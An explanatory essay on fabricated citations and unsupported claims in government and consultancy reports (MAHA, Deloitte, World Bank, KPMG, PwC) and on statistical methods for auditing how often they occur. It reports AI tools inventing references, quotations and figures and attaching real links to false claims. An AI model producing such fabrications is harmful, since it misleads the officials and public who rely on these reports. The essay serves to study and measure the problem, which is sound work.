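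In May 2025, the Trump administration released its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on childhood illness. According to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.'s 'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Fake Studies*, reporters from the news outlet NOTUS spent five days going through the report's 522 citations. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* says that seven of the cited works don't seem to exist. The reporters looked in the journal issues where the articles should have been and contacted the supposed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told them she had not written the paper on adolescent anxiety that the report attributed to her. The administration called the problems minor citation and formatting errors and removed the seven references.

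Deloitte's report for the Australian government reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, explain that the report cited two nonexistent reports by one law professor a dozen times, and a nonexistent report by a Swedish professor twice. An auditor could count these as three invented works or 14 fabricated references. The report also included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the errors. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte's $1.6 million healthcare report for Newfoundland and Labrador also contained false citations, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Errors in Deloitte's Canadian Healthcare Report Spark Scrutiny* (2025).

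The World Bank report was about obesity in South Asia. Muhammad Azam, who studies predatory journals in sports science, examined it after a member of his WhatsApp group noticed that it cited publications he knew to be suspect. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report 'removed for review' of nonexistent references* (2025) found that 14 of the report's 148 references to academic articles were fake. It also checked 32 of the 218 references to policy documents, news articles and other reports, and could not find or verify at least 14. If those 32 were a random sample, between 61 and 132 of the 218 would be untraceable, though some of these would be real pages that have moved.

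KPMG's report described how companies and public bodies use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. After GPTZero identified errors in it, the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that the report's claims about them were wrong, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026).

| Report | Published | Exposed | Time before exposure |
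|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA | 22 May 2025 | 29 May 2025 | 1 week |
| Deloitte Australia | 4 July 2025 | August 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| World Bank | March 2025 | December 2025 | About 9 months |
| KPMG | October 2025 | June 2026 | About 8 months |

The dates for the MAHA report come from PolitiFact, and those for Deloitte from City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI 'made up citations' in report*. The MAHA report had national attention from the day it appeared, while readers had downloaded the World Bank report only 133 times before its removal. But four cases can't show how long fabrications usually go unnoticed, because the table leaves out reports that nobody has exposed.

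### Why these cases give no rate

Investigators choose reports that are prominent or already look suspicious, and nobody knows how many reports exist. The only public systematic scan appears to be one by GPTZero, which sells the tool it used. *Chasing the Hallucinations* describes the company's automated pipeline, which finds and scans public reports from major consulting firms. The scan has the same problem, because GPTZero releases the results one investigation at a time and does not give the number of reports it scanned.

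The first three investigations cover six reports: one from EY Canada, one from KPMG and four from PwC Middle East. Six would be 6% of the reports scanned if the pipeline had scanned 100, but only 0.06% if it had scanned 10,000. GPTZero may also have found other bad reports that it has not yet published. It calls the problem "endemic", which may be true, but six bad reports aren't enough to establish that.

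GPTZero's definition also makes its counts hard to compare with others. In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 15 of 89 citations in an agriculture paper that Accenture produced with IE University, and 16 of 156 in two research papers by Accenture staff. Despite its headline, Tech Times' *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) warns that not all 31 cited studies have been proven nonexistent, since GPTZero also flags real publications with wrong titles, dates or authors. Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in the agriculture paper and said it found no evidence of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it reached that conclusion.

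### A list that an auditor could sample

The auditor could sample from all the reports that one government's departments publish in a year. The auditor could compile the list from the departments' websites and use the government's register of contracts to see how many commissioned reports were never published. This would give an actual rate, though only for that government's published reports.

The auditor would need to save each report on the day it came out. The Australian department quietly replaced Deloitte's report, the World Bank withdrew its own, and the US administration edited the MAHA report within days of its fabrications being exposed. Reports downloaded at the end of the year would therefore contain fewer fabrications than the original readers saw.

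Suppose the departments publish 2,000 reports and the auditor draws 400 at random. If 20 of the 400 contain a fabricated reference, the estimated rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. If each report took five days to check, as the MAHA report did, a team would need about eight years to check all 400, so a program would have to clear the easy references first.

Reference-checking programs will confirm fewer references in reports than in scientific papers, because reports cite many web pages and press releases. Consultancies also tend to give only a title, a publisher and a year. GPTZero could not confidently match 12 of KPMG's 45 citations to any source. A web search can make a fake source look real. EY's report cites a nonexistent McKinsey study that a financial technology blog had cited six months earlier.

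The auditor should count untraceable references separately and run the same check on reports written before chatbots. Links in older reports have had more time to break, so the auditor would have to look for archived copies. Otherwise the baseline would be too high and the estimated rise too small.

### What a lookup cannot find

Deloitte misquoted the judgment in a real case, *Deanna Amato v Commonwealth*, so a program that only looks up the case will find nothing wrong. Deloitte attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26, and somebody has to open the judgment to discover that those paragraphs don't exist.

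Invented figures can also come with real sources. One of the PwC reports says that China has 13 million public charging points for electric vehicles and cites the International Energy Agency's 2025 outlook. GPTZero points out that the outlook gives 3.58 million, and suspects that an AI tool confused charging points with cars, because the agency's data show that 13 million electric cars have been sold in China since 2010.

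A report can also attribute a finding to a study that did not cover the question. The MAHA report cites a review as showing that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, one of the review's statisticians, told NOTUS that the review did not cover psychotherapy. It compared antidepressants with one another and with placebos.

Checking every citation would still miss false statements without a citation. KPMG's report says that the airline Emirates has a chatbot called Sara that can change passengers' flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a robot assistant and can't change bookings.

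### How to audit claims

To find these errors, an auditor has to sample claims instead of references. Zhao and colleagues say this is costly to scale with human checkers, and warn that language models used as checkers may add their own biases.

The auditor first divides the text into statements that someone can check separately. A sentence saying that a power company uses AI agents to forecast the weather and control household appliances contains at least two. The auditor then draws a random sample of these statements, including some without citations, and retrieves the full text of each cited source. For uncited statements, the checkers have to look for evidence themselves.

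Two people independently judge whether the source supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. They should not know whether the author used AI, because a judge who expects fabrications may read the source less charitably. They also need a separate category for sources they can't obtain.

Judging support is less clear-cut than judging whether a work exists, so the auditor has to measure how well the two people agree. Kappa, the measure that the *Lancet* team reported, compares their observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

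*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose they sort 200 claims into supported and unsupported. They agree that 150 are supported and 26 are unsupported, and they disagree about 24, with each accepting 12 that the other rejects. They therefore agree on 176 of the 200 claims, or 88%. Each calls 38 claims, or 19%, unsupported, so they would agree on 0.81² + 0.19², or 69%, by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.61.

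Because of this disagreement, the share of unsupported claims is 13% if both people must reject a claim and 25% if one rejection is enough. Sampling error adds only about 5 percentage points in either direction. A third person should settle the 24 disputed claims, and the auditor should publish the range as well as the final figure.

GPTZero's examination of the KPMG report is the nearest thing to a claim-level audit among the exposed cases. The company judged each citation's accuracy and, for the 33 it could match to a source, whether the source supported the claim. Combining its two sets of verdicts gives this table:

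| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The accurate citations were no more likely than the garbled ones to support KPMG's claims, although only five citations were accurate. A citation checker would have flagged six citations whose sources fully support the claim and passed two whose sources don't.

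The verdicts are rough. GPTZero does not report a second judge or any measure of agreement. It also marked one source as giving only partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, which is irrelevant to whether the source supports the claim.

### How often people misquote real sources

Unsupported claims were common long before chatbots. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources could be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

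Researchers call it a quotation error when a reference does not support the author's claim, whether or not the author quotes it word for word. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, found 46 studies of such errors, covering 32,000 quotations. They set no date limits, and chatbots were available to medical authors only in the last few years before the review, so the literature it describes was mostly written by people.

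An earlier review by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), predates AI chatbots. It combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error and 11.9% a major one. Error rates varied a lot between studies, and the lowest was 6.7%. For comparison, Naddaf and Quill's minimum is 1.6%, but that is the share of papers with a nonexistent reference, not the share of references that don't exist.

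In the KPMG report, 14 of the 33 matched sources (42%) did not support the claims they were cited for. With so few sources, the 95% interval is 27% to 59%, well above 11.9%. This gap doesn't show that AI triples or quadruples the error rate, because GPTZero chose the report for its bad citations, and claims about corporate technology differ from claims in medical papers.

To measure what AI has added, an auditor therefore needs a baseline here too. Suppose 12% of claims in reports from before chatbots lack support, and 15% do now. The auditor would need about 2,000 claims from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If two people each spend 15 minutes on every claim, the work would take 2,000 hours. It would take longer if unsupported claims cluster in particular reports, as fabricated references do.

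### Multiplying by a fixed ratio

Mohammad Hosseini told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are the "tip of the iceberg", and that researchers are far from being able to detect the inaccurate and biased citations underneath. It is tempting to estimate the rest of the iceberg from the tip. If each fabricated reference comes with *k* other fabrications on average, then

all fabrications = fabricated references × (1 + *k*).

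For a set of reports with 100 fabricated references, the answer depends almost entirely on *k*:

| Other fabrications per fabricated reference | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 |
| 3 | 400 |
| 20 | 2,100 |

The exposed cases don't suggest any particular value. NOTUS describes three misreported studies and seven nonexistent ones in the MAHA report, a ratio of about 0.4. GPTZero lists 13 unsupported claims and four fake citations in the four PwC reports, a ratio of about 3. One of those four reports has three unsupported claims and no fake citations, so it has no finite ratio. KPMG's report may also have no fake citations, because all 33 citations that GPTZero could match led to real sources. These ratios are probably too low, since neither NOTUS nor GPTZero checked every claim. But some of the unsupported claims may be ordinary human misreadings.

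Even a correct ratio would soon be out of date, because better tools remove fabricated references more easily than false claims. Suppose a set of reports contains 100 fabricated references and 500 other fabrications, so *k* is 5. Authors then start using a citation checker that removes 90 of the fabricated references but none of the other fabrications. The true total falls 15%, from 600 to 510, and *k* rises to 50. An analyst who still uses the old ratio will estimate a total of 10 × 6 = 60 and report a fall of 90%.

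Some authors may also replace a fabricated reference with a real work on the same topic that doesn't support the claim. If they do this for half of the 90, they add 45 unsupported claims to the set, and the true total is 555.

Chatbots that search the web have a similar effect, because they can supply a real link for a false claim. A web address in one of the PwC reports contains "utm_source=chatgpt.com", a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. GPTZero found just one fake citation in that report, but the cited sources supported none of the three claims it chose to check.

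The auditor of the 400 government reports could measure the ratio instead of assuming it by checking 20 claims in each of 60 randomly chosen reports every year. Those 1,200 claims would be enough to estimate the rate of unsupported claims without the ratio. The reference counts from the other 340 reports would make that estimate more precise only if reports with more fabricated references also tend to have more false claims. GPTZero says its findings show such a correlation, but it examined only reports that its citation checker had flagged, so it can't compare them with unflagged reports.
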